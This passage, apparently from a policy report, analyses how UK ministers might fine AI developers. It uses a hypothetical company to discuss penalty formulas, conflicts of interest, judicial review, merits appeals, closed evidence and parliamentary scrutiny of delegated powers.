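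The minister would then send Larkfield a notice of intent. Under the 2008 Act, the notice must give the grounds for the proposed penalty and allow at least 28 days for a reply. OFSI gives companies 30 business days and tells them how it calculated the penalty. It normally accepts replies only in writing, so that it has a clear record, and normally ignores comments from third parties unless the company includes them in its own reply. This rule on third parties would be valuable for AI, because if an American trade official telephoned about Larkfield's fine, the minister would have to disregard the call.

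In its reply, the company may offer an undertaking, which is a promise to do something, including paying money, for the benefit of people affected by the offence. The 2008 Act requires the regulator to consider accepting it. Larkfield could offer to compensate the town that lost its water. An offer to build a data centre on the other side of the country would not qualify, because it would not benefit the people who lost their water.

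### Narrowing a £100 million choice

A formula can restrict a minister most when it governs the amount of the penalty. Suppose an AI law sets a maximum fine of £100 million but no other limit. The minister could then choose any sum from zero to £100 million.

Now suppose that the law divides breaches into five bands of seriousness, each covering a fifth of the maximum penalty, and lists the facts that place a breach in each band. Larkfield's breach falls into the middle band, 40–60%, so the starting figure must be between £40 million and £60 million. The law also gives a fixed 30% discount because the company reported the breach voluntarily. The final penalty must therefore be between £28 million and £42 million, which leaves the minister a range of £14 million instead of £100 million.

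Small details determine how much a formula restricts the minister. The table applies several variants, including the levels and discounts in OFSI's guidance, to the same £100 million maximum.

| Rule for setting the fine | Lowest fine | Highest fine | Minister's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum only | £0 | £100m | £100m |
| 40–60% band, fixed 30% discount | £28m | £42m | £14m |
| 40–60% band, discount of up to 30% | £28m | £60m | £32m |
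| Fixed 30% discount, but the minister can move the case up or down one band | £14m | £56m | £42m |
| OFSI's Level 3, with any of its discounts | £0 | £75m | £75m |
| OFSI's Level 4, with any of its discounts | £22.5m | £100m | £77.5m |

OFSI sets these levels by rating the severity of a breach as low, medium or high and the company's conduct as mitigating, neutral or aggravating. Level 1 usually leads to a private warning and Level 2 to a published finding without a fine. At Level 3 the starting figure can be up to 75% of the maximum, and at Level 4 it is normally between 75% and 100%. OFSI then adds up the discounts, which can reduce the starting figure by up to 70%, as A&O Shearman's *OFSI updates financial sanctions enforcement framework* noted. OFSI can depart from any part of this process in a suitable case.

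Such wide levels are tolerable for OFSI because officials apply them to many kinds of breach. Some levels also include political judgements that the law permits. For example, OFSI treats a breach as more severe if the sanctions concerned are a strategic priority for British foreign policy. In an AI law, a factor like "importance to the UK's technology strategy" would let a minister lawfully move Larkfield into a lower band because it was building a laboratory.

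OFSI applied this method in the Citibank case in August 2026. It rated the severity as high and the conduct as aggravating, which put the case at Level 4. It chose a starting figure of £7.89 million, 80% of the legal maximum of £9.86 million. It then took off 20% for disclosure and cooperation and another 20% because the bank settled. The final fine was £4.73 million, or 48% of the maximum.

Citibank did not get the full 30% discount for disclosure, partly because it had not volunteered breaches worth about £6.9 million and had been slow to report others worth about £4 million. A fixed discount would have forced OFSI to choose between 30% and nothing. The narrower range in the Larkfield example has this drawback, because a company that reports everything on the first day gets the same reduction as one that reports most of it a month later. The law could set a strict test for the discount,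 such as a complete report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, but some honest companies would fail it.

The formula also leaves out one of Macrory's principles, that nobody should profit from a breach. If Larkfield saved £50 million by skipping safety tests, the formula's highest fine of £42 million would still leave it £8 million better off. The minister could take away the £50 million and add the fine of £28–42 million, for a total of £78–92 million, which is still below the maximum.

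But someone would have to estimate the gain. Macrory accepted that this can be difficult, and it would be especially hard if a developer had launched a model three weeks early. One economist might value those weeks at £10 million and another at £80 million, depending on how many customers each thinks Larkfield took from its rivals. A minister who could choose between the economists would regain most of the freedom that the formula took away. Unless an independent assessor made the estimate, it would be safer to remove only gains that appear in the company's accounts, such as the money it saved by not running tests.

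Macrory also recommended that variable fines have no legal maximum. That makes some sense if the regulator is independent and a tribunal hears appeals. But if a minister imposed fines with no maximum, every percentage in the formula would apply to a figure the minister had chosen.

### Reasons and publication

A minister who must explain a decision in writing will find some motives difficult to state. The 2008 Act requires the final notice to state the grounds for the penalty, but general grounds can leave the most important choice unexplained. In the Citibank case, OFSI made nine points to justify its 20% discount for disclosure. It listed the factors that made the case serious, but said much less about why the starting figure was 80% of the maximum and not 75% or 95%. The ministerial review of Standard Chartered's fine left a similar gap in the explanation.

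With a £100 million maximum, starting figures of 75% and 95% differ by £20 million before discounts. An AI law could require the minister to compare each starting figure with those in earlier cases. The first few decisions would then strongly influence later ones, so they would need special care. If the first offender received a light penalty, the minister, or a successor who wanted to be stricter, would find it harder to penalise the second one harshly.

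Publication lets people outside the department test the reasons. OFSI normally names the company and publishes a summary once the time for requesting a review has passed or the review is over. It needs strong reasons to keep a case unpublished, though it can publish an anonymous report if naming the company would be disproportionate. The 2008 Act also requires regulators to report the penalties they impose and the undertakings they accept, but the minister who gave a regulator its power can waive this where publication would be "inappropriate". A minister who decided the cases should not also be able to waive publication.

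### Decisions in the minister's name

When an Act allows the Secretary of State to impose a penalty, the minister rarely considers the case personally. Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, officials can usually decide in the minister's name. Their decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament.

Having a career civil servant decide on a penalty can protect the decision from politics. A civil servant does not raise money for the party or worry about losing a marginal seat, and probably does not know Larkfield's chief executive socially.

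The same principle makes it hard to tell who made a decision. The letter to Larkfield would present the decision as the secretary of state's whether the minister had spent a week on it or never heard of the company. A minister could leave most cases to officials but personally decide one that involved a friend, or could privately tell an official what they thought and let the official sign. If that decision caused a scandal, the minister could truthfully say that an official had taken it.

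OFSI's *Monetary Penalties Guidance Jan 2022* (2022) had a chapter on "The right of Ministerial review". In OFSI's *Monetary Penalty and Enforcement Guidance Aug 2023* (2023), the equivalent chapter was called "The right of review", because by then a minister could leave the review to a senior official. The new title is more accurate, but a company that asks for a review does not know in advance whether a minister or an official will carry it out.

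Parliament can exclude the Carltona principle, but if the drafting is unclear, the courts may have to decide years later whether it did. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, but the court held that the law required the Northern Ireland secretary to consider it personally. Larkfield's lawyers would look for a similar argument if an AI Act didn't make clear whether the minister had to decide on a penalty personally.

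It would probably be best for the Act to have a senior official decide and to bar the minister from intervening in a particular case. If Parliament wanted ministers to make the final decision, each decision could name the official responsible and record whether a minister or special adviser had seen the file. The Act should also exclude AISI's staff from making these decisions. They are civil servants, so if a minister in their department held the power, one of them could in principle sign the fine, and testing would no longer be separate from punishment.

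### Conflicts of interest and contact with companies

Under the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct that prime ministers issue to their governments, ministers must avoid any conflict, real or apparent, between their public duties and their private interests. New ministers declare those interests to the senior civil servant in their department. An independent adviser can investigate a suspected breach, but the prime minister decides what happens to the minister. Courts do not enforce the Code as law.

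The Code is useful if a minister owns shares in Larkfield or is married to one of its directors. It does much less about a minister who has spent a year persuading Larkfield to build a data centre, because attracting investment is part of the job. In AI enforcement, a conflict arising from the minister's public role is more likely than one arising from private interests, and the minister cannot remove it by selling shares.

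Recusal, or stepping aside from a case, has the same weakness, because the prime minister chooses the replacement, who belongs to the same government and wants the same investment. Recusal is legally easy, since an Act that gives a power to "the Secretary of State" usually allows any secretary of state to use it. After Vince Cable's remarks about Rupert Murdoch, the BSkyB case went to another minister within hours.

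Clear rules on when ministers must recuse themselves would at least stop them from judging their own impartiality. An Act could require recusal if a minister had worked for the company in the past five years, received a donation from it, commented publicly on the case, or negotiated with it in the past year. The last condition would exclude most of the ministers who deal with AI, and perhaps the prime minister, because they work so closely with these companies. This is another argument for leaving the decision to an official.

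Recusal also depends on someone knowing about the contact. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually months later, with only a few words on the subject of each. An entry such as "To discuss AI" could refer to a conversation about hospital software or a request to drop a fine. Under the Code, a minister who discusses official business at a private event should tell the department about anything significant, but the minister decides what is significant. In the BSkyB case, many of the most revealing messages came from a special adviser, whose texts would not have appeared in these lists.

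A penalty file could also include a log of every contact about the case. Everyone involved would record these contacts from the day the case opened, including calls from other ministers and messages on private phones, and the department would publish the log with its decision. Someone acting corruptly would leave out the worst entry, but the rule would still be useful because the company has its own copy of the messages, so a minister who hid a contact would risk being caught in a lie.

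### Where the money goes

If a regulator keeps the fines it collects, it has a reason to impose too many. Macrory recommended that regulators neither keep the money nor control how the government spends it, and warned against tying staff bonuses to enforcement. Under the 2008 Act the fines go into general government funds, usually the Consolidated Fund, which is the government's main account. OFSI's fines go there too.

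The same rule removes a small temptation for the minister, because a £42 million fine would be useful to a department but would make no noticeable difference to the government as a whole. A payment made in place of a fine is a greater danger. If Larkfield gave £35 million to a government laboratory and the minister then dropped the fine, the department would gain money for its own project and the company would get favourable publicity. To prevent this, the law could forbid the minister to accept anything of value while a case is open, except compensation for people harmed by the breach.

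### An end date for interim powers

A power that Parliament intends to be temporary needs an end date. The 2008 Act requires a minister to review each new penalty power after three years and put the results before Parliament, but the power continues even if the review is highly critical.

A sunset clause, which ends a power automatically unless Parliament acts, is stricter. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 lapsed after two years. But a power can last longer if ministers can renew it through secondary legislation. The home secretary's powers to restrict terrorism suspects under the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 last five years at a time, and Parliament approved their renewal in 2016 and 2021. Renewal may have been justified, but a debate on a short order gives MPs little chance to change how a power works.

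An interim AI power could therefore expire after three years unless a new Act extended it. MPs could then amend the safeguards in light of the first cases. The law would also have to cover breaches that occurred shortly before the power expired. Otherwise Larkfield could delay its reply until then, or a friendly minister could let the time run out. The timing of the Westferry decision similarly saved the property developer from a new charge.

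An expiry date would give developers that disliked the penalties a strong reason to delay the creation of a regulator, because if they succeeded, the power would end with nothing to replace it. Parliament could reduce that risk by naming an existing regulator to take over on the expiry date if ministers had not set up a new one, so that the government would gain nothing by waiting.

### When nobody opens a case

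The formula applies only after a minister has decided to pursue a breach, and it makes that earlier decision matter more. A minister who wanted to be lenient with Larkfield could once have imposed a token fine of £2 million. If the lowest possible fine is £28 million, the minister can be lenient only by finding no breach or never opening a case. Mandatory minimum sentences in the United States have had a similar effect, because they restrict judges but still let prosecutors choose a charge that carries no minimum.

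One safeguard is to give an honest minister a lenient option that the public can see. OFSI, for example, can publish its findings without imposing a fine. Before naming a company, it allows 30 business days for a reply, but the company has no right under the penalty procedure to a ministerial review or a tribunal appeal. A minister responsible for AI could use the same option to put a minor breach on record without imposing an excessive fine.

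Macrory's annual justification is the closest his review comes to a remedy for inaction. Each year, regulators would explain their general strategy and why they had chosen particular kinds of enforcement. Readers could learn from this that a minister had fined nobody since taking office. They would learn less about a single case, because a report that "four matters closed without formal action" would not show that one of them involved Larkfield and a town without water.

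A duty to publish reasons for inaction would be more specific. The comply-or-explain duty discussed earlier would cover AISI's findings, but a case might also begin with an incident report from a water company or a complaint from a former engineer. The department could number each credible report and record its outcome, with reasons. This would be impractical for many regulators, since those in Macrory's review sent at least 400,000 warning letters a year, but an AI minister might have only a dozen cases.

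Suppose the minister closes the Larkfield case and explains that the agent was following the water company's instructions. The water company would know whether that was true and could publish the instructions. But if the minister wrote only that a penalty was "not in the public interest", nobody could check it. The duty to give reasons would therefore need to limit the minister to a short list of reasons and require supporting facts for any reason given. The list could include that no breach took place, that the evidence was too weak, or that the breach was too minor to justify the cost of a case.

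A minister could avoid giving reasons by never formally closing a case. Larkfield's case might stay "under review" until the company had signed the contract for its data centre. A one-year deadline would help, because a department that missed it would have to publish how long the case had been open and explain the delay. It would have to give new reasons for a second extension.

Publicity can also harm companies that have done nothing wrong. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating, but dropped the main part of the plan the following year after strong opposition from industry and politicians. An AI law could allow a company to be named only where the minister accepted that it had broken a rule, and require the reasons in other cases to be published without names. With so few developers, journalists would often guess the company anyway.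 That seems acceptable if the published reasons show clearly that the company was cleared.

The duty would not address unreported breaches or stop a minister from quietly asking officials to leave a company alone before the department had registered the case. A rule on government spending offers a better model for preventing such requests. A senior civil servant who thinks a minister's plan is improper or poor value can insist on a written instruction before spending the money, and the government normally publishes it. In AI cases, officials could likewise open an investigation whenever a report met a set threshold, and stop early only on a minister's written and published instruction. In the Westferry case, by contrast, the minister's insistence on a deadline became public only after litigation and pressure from MPs.

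Officials may still guess what a minister wants and close a case themselves, leaving no instruction to publish. Someone from outside the department would have to read the closed files to detect this. With a dozen cases a year, that person could read all of them rather than a sample.

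## Appeals, court review and parliamentary scrutiny

A developer that a minister has fined knows about the decision and can challenge it in court itself. The court can do more if Parliament has provided a merits appeal, in which judges can decide the case again, than if the company has only judicial review.

### What a fined developer could argue

If Larkfield thought the fine was political, its most direct argument in judicial review would be that the minister had used the power for an improper purpose. The leading case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), which began when dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board paid them too little. The agriculture minister could have sent the complaint to an investigating committee but refused, partly because people would then expect him to carry out its recommendations. The House of Lords held that a minister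 must use a discretion to promote the purposes of the Act that gives it, and that avoiding political trouble was not one of them. The farmers gained little from winning, because the minister declined to act on the committee's report even though it upheld their complaint.

A fine intended to punish Larkfield's chief executive for mocking the prime minister would clearly be unlawful under *Padfield*, but Larkfield would have to prove the motive. Public bodies owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose the relevant facts even if these harm their case. However, ministers seldom put improper reasons in writing, so disclosure may not reveal the motive.

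Apparent bias is easier to prove, because the company need not show what the minister was thinking. The modern test comes from *Porter v Magill* (2001). Shirley Porter, the Conservative leader of Westminster council, had pursued a policy of selling council homes in marginal wards to people more likely to vote for her party. The council's auditor, John Magill, held her responsible for the money lost. She argued that he appeared biased because he had announced his provisional findings at a press conference. The House of Lords asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, and decided that such an observer would not. It also held that councillors may not use public powers for electoral advantage, and Porter was liable for more than £26 million.

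The minister in Westferry conceded apparent bias. But courts accept that ministers have policies, so a speech calling for tougher treatment of AI developers would probably not disqualify a minister from deciding Larkfield's case, though a remark that Larkfield needed to be taught a lesson might.

Larkfield could also argue that the procedure was unfair, for example if the minister relied on test logs that the company had never seen. Its last resort would be to argue that the decision was irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister could have reached it. This is very hard to show, since a £42 million fine is not irrational just because £30 million would have been more sensible.

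Even when a judicial review succeeds, the court often cancels the decision and returns the case to the same department, which can impose the same fine again with better reasons. The court must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the department's mistake.

### Article 6 and punitive fines

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone, including companies, the right to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal in any decision on their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. A minister is not an independent tribunal, and whether judicial review makes up for this depends on the kind of decision.

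In *Alconbury* (2001) landowners and developers objected that ministers were deciding planning cases in which the government's own policies were at stake. The House of Lords accepted that the minister was not impartial but found no breach of Article 6, because the courts could review whether the decision was lawful. The judges thought that elected politicians, not judges, should decide what the public interest requires in planning. They also relied on the planning inspectors, who held public inquiries and established the facts before the minister decided.

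In *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed on a company for fixing the price of diabetes tests. Italian law called the fine administrative, but the court treated it as criminal for the purposes of Article 6 because it was severe and aimed to punish and deter. An administrative body could still impose such a fine, provided that a court with "full jurisdiction" could then overturn the decision on both the facts and the law.

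A fine on Larkfield for giving the government a false figure would be much closer to *Menarini*, because it would punish past conduct and the dispute would be about facts. An order to suspend a model that hospitals use would be closer to *Alconbury*, since the minister would be weighing one danger to the public against another. So Parliament could reasonably leave stop orders to judicial review and allow merits appeals against fines. The investment screening Act already makes this distinction. A company can challenge an order to sell its shares only by judicial review, but it can ask the High Court to cancel or reduce a fine.

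*Menarini* leaves open how deeply a court must examine technical evidence. The company lost because most of the judges were satisfied that the Italian courts had properly checked the authority's work. A dissenting judge objected that those courts could not replace the authority's technical assessments with their own. A British government could therefore argue that a tribunal may largely defer to AISI's scientific judgements.

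If an AI Act provided only for judicial review, a British court might widen its review to satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, or declare the Act incompatible with the Convention. A declaration would leave the Act in force until Parliament changed it. The Conservatives and Reform UK have both promised to leave the Convention, which is a good reason to write a right of appeal into the Act.

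The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers uneven protection. When MPs considered the bill in February, Narayan told them that clause 22 would adapt the existing enforcement and appeal rules to the newly covered companies, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 22* (2026). Larkfield could thus appeal to a tribunal against a fine for breaking the ordinary cyber rules. The bill provided no such appeal against the much larger fines for disobeying national security directions, and the Lords Constitution Committee recommended one in its *3rd Report* (2026).

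Lord Clement-Jones turned that recommendation into an amendment, which appears in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026). A company would have 28 days to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which would decide the case on its merits and could make any decision open to the minister. That wording would apparently let the tribunal increase a fine as well as reduce it. The company would not have to pay until the appeal ended. At 5% interest, delaying payment of a £42 million fine for two years would be worth about £4 million to the company, so the law should add interest to the fine.

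According to UK Parliament, Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, answered the committee's report on 20 October, and the committee's chair, Lord Strathclyde, wrote back two days later. If the bill becomes law without a right of appeal on the facts, a company could be fined 10% of its worldwide turnover and be unable to have a court reconsider them.

### A disputed test result in court

Suppose Larkfield reports a 1% breach rate, AISI casts doubt on it by finding 6 breaches in 200 runs, and the minister fines Larkfield £42 million for reporting it. Larkfield responds with its own test, in which the agent broke the limits in 11 of 1,000 runs. If the two tests had measured the same thing, six or more of the 17 breaches would have fallen among AISI's 200 runs by chance only about 5% of the time. AISI may have been unlucky, but it is also quite possible that the two laboratories used different safety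 filters.

| Larkfield's complaint | Judicial review | Merits appeal |
|---|---|---|
| AISI switched off the filters and the minister never asked about them | The court can cancel the fine if no reasonable minister would have gone ahead without asking | The tribunal can hear evidence on which filters matter and ask for a new test |
| Larkfield's own test gave 1.1% | The court checks that the minister considered it, but normally won't choose between the tests | The tribunal can question both sides' experts and prefer either result |
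| AISI withheld the logs | The court can cancel the fine as unfair | The tribunal can order AISI to hand them over and then decide the case |
| £42 million is too much | The court can intervene if the minister broke the formula or the sum was irrational | The tribunal can substitute its own figure |

A reviewing court can correct a mistake about a fact that is uncontentious and easy to verify, such as a model's version number, but the agent's true breach rate does not meet that test.

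A tribunal could ask the two laboratories to agree on the filters and run the agent 2,000 more times. If the agent broke the limits in 32 of those runs (1.6%), Larkfield's figure would probably be wrong, because a true rate of 1% would produce a result that high less than 1% of the time. But the error would be much smaller than AISI's 3% had suggested, and the tribunal might move the breach down one band of seriousness. The formula described earlier, with its 30% discount, would then require a fine of between £14 million and £28 million.

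Judges could easily misunderstand such evidence, and a merits appeal might replace AISI's mistakes with their own. The Competition Appeal Tribunal deals with a similar problem by having economists, accountants and other specialists sit with a legally qualified chair. An AI tribunal could include someone who has designed model evaluations, with no recent ties to AISI or the company.

### Challenges to national security decisions

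Courts are much more cautious when a minister relies on national security. The best recent evidence comes from cases under the National Security and Investment Act, although the companies bringing those cases had been ordered to sell shares, not fined.

LetterOne, an investment group whose ultimate owners included Russians under sanctions, bought the British broadband company Upp in January 2021. In December 2022 the business secretary ordered it to sell all its shares in Upp. LetterOne accepted that the government could impose some conditions, but argued that an independent auditor, limits on access to information and other controls would have been enough. In *LetterOne v SSBEIS*, Farbey (2024) rejected the company's challenge to the order after a four-day High Court hearing.

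LetterOne argued that diplomacy had influenced the order. Officials had told the minister that the diplomatic risks were low if he forced a sale and medium to high if he did not, and that allies might think a weaker remedy too soft. Farbey rejected the argument because the minister had also received a note setting out the legal test and had marked the passage by hand, so she saw no reason to think he had misunderstood or misapplied the test.

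This was a fair reading of those documents, but it shows how hard it would be for Larkfield to win an improper-purpose claim. A file might contain a correct statement of the law and a page on how the US government would react to a fine. If the minister marked the statement of law but was influenced by the page on the US reaction, a court would probably uphold the decision. Parliament could reduce the problem by keeping diplomatic and economic advice out of penalty files. Officials put such advice in investment files to give the minister context, but it has no obvious use in deciding whether a company reported an incident on time.

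LetterOne also argued that the minister should have considered less drastic powers in telecoms and data protection law. Farbey replied that the courts had no power, or almost none, to review a minister's choice between national security powers. This choice could matter a great deal to an AI developer. Under the cyber bill, a minister might pursue Larkfield through the ordinary rules, which allow an appeal to a tribunal, or issue a national security direction and threaten a much larger fine.

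Some parts of the judgment would help a company. When ministers decide personally, the court judges whether the decision was rational by the papers the ministers saw, not by what their officials knew. If AISI had told officials that the filters were off and nobody told the minister, the department could not rely on the officials' knowledge. Farbey also decided for herself whether the procedure was fair, and found that it was, because LetterOne had made three sets of written arguments and met officials twice.

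The government has also won the later cases. In *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), two High Court judges considered an order to sell a Scottish chip company. Zar's *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* explains that they found a flaw in the government's procedure, but not one serious enough to invalidate the order. LetterOne then went to the Court of Appeal because it had sold Upp for what it considered far less than its true value. In November 2025 the court ruled that LetterOne had no right to full compensation and confirmed the government's wide discretion, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*.

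Paul, Weiss' *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation* describes this as the third judgment under the Act and says it showed significant deference to ministers. The three judgments, which concern two orders, suggest that a company will struggle to overturn a decision if the minister followed the procedure and can point to a real security risk, but they are too few to show how the courts would treat a plainly vindictive minister.

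### Closed evidence

In the LetterOne case the government relied partly on secret material. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can allow a "closed material procedure", in which the judge sees such evidence but the company and its own lawyers do not. Security-cleared barristers called special advocates represent the company's interests in the closed hearings. Once they have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the company without permission. The company may receive a "gist", a short summary of the evidence it cannot see.

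An AI developer's defence could suffer seriously because a special advocate cannot show it the secret evidence. Suppose intelligence officers say that a pattern in Larkfield's server logs shows the theft of a model. One of Larkfield's engineers might recognise the pattern at once as a routine backup, but the special advocate could not show it to her. Special advocates would therefore need their own technical expert. In Britain, many of the people with both the security clearance and the technical knowledge probably work for AISI or the intelligence agencies, so they would often have to criticise colleagues.

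The courts have set some limits on the use of secret evidence. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which could confine a person at home for much of the day, must know enough of the case to give the special advocate effective instructions. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that this minimum did not apply to a Home Office employee who claimed that he had lost his security clearance through discrimination. It is unclear which approach a court would take to a fine on a company. An AI Act could avoid the dispute by barring ministers from fining a company on evidence whose gist it has not seen.

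### Challenging a decision to go easy

Nearly all of these procedures help only the company. If the minister let Larkfield off, the town that lost its water could not appeal. Residents or a campaign group could ask for judicial review, but they would need a sufficient interest in the matter, enough money for a court case and, above all, some knowledge of what had happened.

Such challenges sometimes succeed. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged the foreign secretary's decision to spend £234 million of aid on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which officials had called a very bad buy. The press and MPs had linked the aid to an arms deal. The High Court ruled the spending unlawful because the law allowed aid only for promoting development and the project was economically unsound. The clear statutory purpose helped the campaigners more than evidence of a bad motive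 would have, since the court did not have to decide whether arms sales were the real motive.

Courts more often rule for the decision-maker. In 2010 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, gave up as much as £20 million in interest to settle a dispute with the bank Goldman Sachs. One of the authority's lawyers told parliamentary committees about the deal, and the campaign group UK Uncut challenged it in court. Emails showed that a senior official had worried about embarrassing the chancellor, because the bank had threatened to withdraw from a code of conduct on tax that the chancellor was promoting. In 2013 the judge said the settlement was "not a glorious episode" in the authority's history but held that it was lawful. A minister's decision to spare Larkfield to avoid a similar embarrassment might well survive judicial review too.

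A court that found such a decision unlawful would normally order the minister to reconsider it. The minister could then reach the same result, as happened after *Padfield*.

Parliament could give outsiders a better way to challenge a decision not to act. Since 2013 the Crown Prosecution Service has let victims ask for a review of a decision not to prosecute. Under competition law, third parties with a sufficient interest can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal against some decisions about another company, including a finding that it did not break the rules. An AI Act could let the water company, or anyone else harmed by an incident, appeal against a decision to close the case, though rivals might abuse a wider right of appeal.

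### How Parliament approves the rules

Parliament's control over secondary legislation depends on the procedure the Act specifies. In August, the government added provisions for directions about risky vendors to the cyber bill, in a package of 64 amendments. The *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) explains the procedures for these directions.

| What ministers want to do | Procedure | What Parliament can do |
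|---|---|---|
| Specify which organisations they may direct | Draft affirmative | Both Houses must approve the regulations first |
| The same, in an urgent case | Made affirmative | The regulations take effect at once and lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them |
| Set the time frame for deciding on a direction | Negative | The regulations become law unless either House votes to annul them |
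| Make organisations refer contracts to the government | Draft affirmative | Both Houses must approve the regulations first |
| Issue a direction about a particular vendor | None | Parliament has no vote |

DCMS argued that full debate would ensure ministers used the power proportionately. But MPs would be debating who could receive a direction. Even if both Houses approved a sensible list of water companies, the government could still misuse directions to those companies against a particular AI developer.

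The department chose the weakest parliamentary procedure for the rules on the time frame because it considered them procedural and uncontroversial. But they would determine when the time limit starts and pauses, and Westferry showed how much the date of a decision can be worth. The Commons last annulled a piece of secondary legislation in 1979.

In urgent cases, the 28-day period would not include long recesses, so regulations made in late July could last well into the autumn without a vote. If they lapsed, anything the minister had already done under them would remain valid, and the minister could make new ones. Some emergencies justify acting before a vote, but to prevent abuse, an AI Act could forbid ministers from remaking lapsed regulations without Parliament's approval.

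The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers a bill would give ministers before the bill passes. Its *7th Report* (2026), published on 21 July, covered the cyber bill and eight others. Lord Clement-Jones tabled two amendments in response. One would have stopped ministers from using regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for their own code of practice. The other would have stopped them from using regulations to change what their reports on the cyber rules must cover. Both powers deserve attention, because a minister who can change what the reports must cover can leave out the most awkward subject.

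The committee can only advise, and a government can bypass its report by amending the bill afterwards. The *7th Report* came out a month before the vendor amendments and three months before the AI clause, though DCMS sent the committee its memorandum on the vendor amendments.

### Rewriting the Online Safety Act

A dispute in the spring of 2026 showed how little a vote on regulations may achieve. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, sets duties for internet platforms. After people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexual images of women and children, Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the images because of gaps in the Act's coverage of chatbots.

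In March the government proposed to close the gap through two other bills, one on crime and one on children's welfare. Both contained "Henry VIII clauses", which let ministers change an Act of Parliament through regulations. The change to the crime bill would have let ministers amend any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Yan (2026) reported in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* that Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises a network of online safety groups, compared the new material to a third of the Act.

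In the Lords, Home Office minister Lord Hanson said the power was deliberately broad because no stable line separates one kind of chatbot from another. He promised a consultation and a vote in both Houses. Baroness Kidron objected that one person in one department would have "absolute power to change absolutely everything" that Parliament had spent years debating. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that peers approved the power anyway.

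Lord Hanson had a reasonable case. Chatbots change faster than Parliament can pass Acts, and the criminologist Elena Martellozzo told Yan that the powers were tied to specific harms and did not necessarily give ministers unlimited discretion. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments* reported that the Constitution Committee accepted that ministers need delegated powers for details, but criticised successive governments for using broad ones to decide policy.

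The promised vote is a limited safeguard because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole. Suppose a minister used a similar power over AI to introduce compulsory incident reporting, a legal right to test models, and an exemption for any developer with a "strategic partnership" with the government. MPs who wanted the first two would have to accept the third as well. If the proposals were in a bill, MPs could remove the exemption by amendment.

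The exemption would also be easier for companies to obtain. Critics told Yan that technology companies could lobby a few ministers instead of hundreds of MPs, and that rules made with so little debate would be easier for companies to challenge. The second concern has a sound legal basis, because British courts can cancel regulations that exceed the power Parliament gave, but cannot cancel an Act. A hurried rule could be too generous to one developer and still be cancelled after another challenged it in court.

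Ministers could safely use regulations to update a technical threshold or the format of an incident report. Parliament should keep the maximum fine, the grounds for leniency, the right of appeal and the list of exemptions in the Act, so that a minister could not change them without a bill.

### What Parliament learns afterwards

Once ministers start using a power, MPs depend on what the government tells them. The government's amendments would require it to publish a notice of each vendor direction, with a summary and reasons, but it could leave out anything that would harm national security or unreasonably damage a company's business. An annual report would give the number of directions ministers had issued, changed and withdrawn, and the kinds of services the recipients provided. Viscount Camrose and two other peers wanted the report to explain the directions that followed compulsory referrals,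 according to the House of Lords list.

The government's version would not require the report to disclose whether every direction concerned the same AI developer. An annual report on AI penalties could give the starting figure, the final penalty and the time taken in each case, alongside the record of closed cases suggested earlier.

Security directions also raise the question of parliamentary scrutiny, which Ben Spencer pursued in the Commons committee. In a letter of 19 February, quoted by Parallel Parliament, the minister said that the government would by default lay copies of directions before Parliament. Where national security prevented this, "alternative options for scrutiny could be used". This is a much weaker commitment than the plain "Yes" he had given Spencer nine days earlier. The obvious alternative is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material.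 They could read a direction about Larkfield's model and press the minister in private, though they might be unable to tell other MPs what was wrong with the direction.

Select committees can call witnesses, ask for papers and embarrass a minister in public, and pressure from MPs helped get the Westferry documents released. But committees cannot impose or cancel a fine, and a government with a majority can usually resist a demand for papers. Committees also need to know whom to question. In August DCMS wrote that the government had not yet decided whether DCMS or the Cabinet Office would use the new direction powers. An AI Act could name one committee to receive every penalty decision and every explanation for closing a case, with the secret parts going to the Intelligence and Security Committee. If a prime minister moves the penalty power to another department, the reporting duty should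 move with it.

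## Giving the penalty decision to a regulator, a court or the European Commission

A prime minister can move a penalty power between departments, and Parliament can take it away from ministers altogether. In the early 2000s Parliament removed two ministerial powers over particular companies and people: deciding whether most mergers could go ahead and how long a murderer must spend in prison.

### Two powers that ministers lost

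Under the Fair Trading Act 1973, the trade secretary decided whether to send a merger for a detailed inquiry and, if the inquiry found against the merger, whether to block it. The test was the public interest, which could include jobs, exports or almost anything else. From 1984 trade secretaries said they would look mainly at competition, but any successor could drop that policy, so companies still had reason to lobby the minister. By 2001 the Labour government had concluded that specialists would decide more predictably than ministers.

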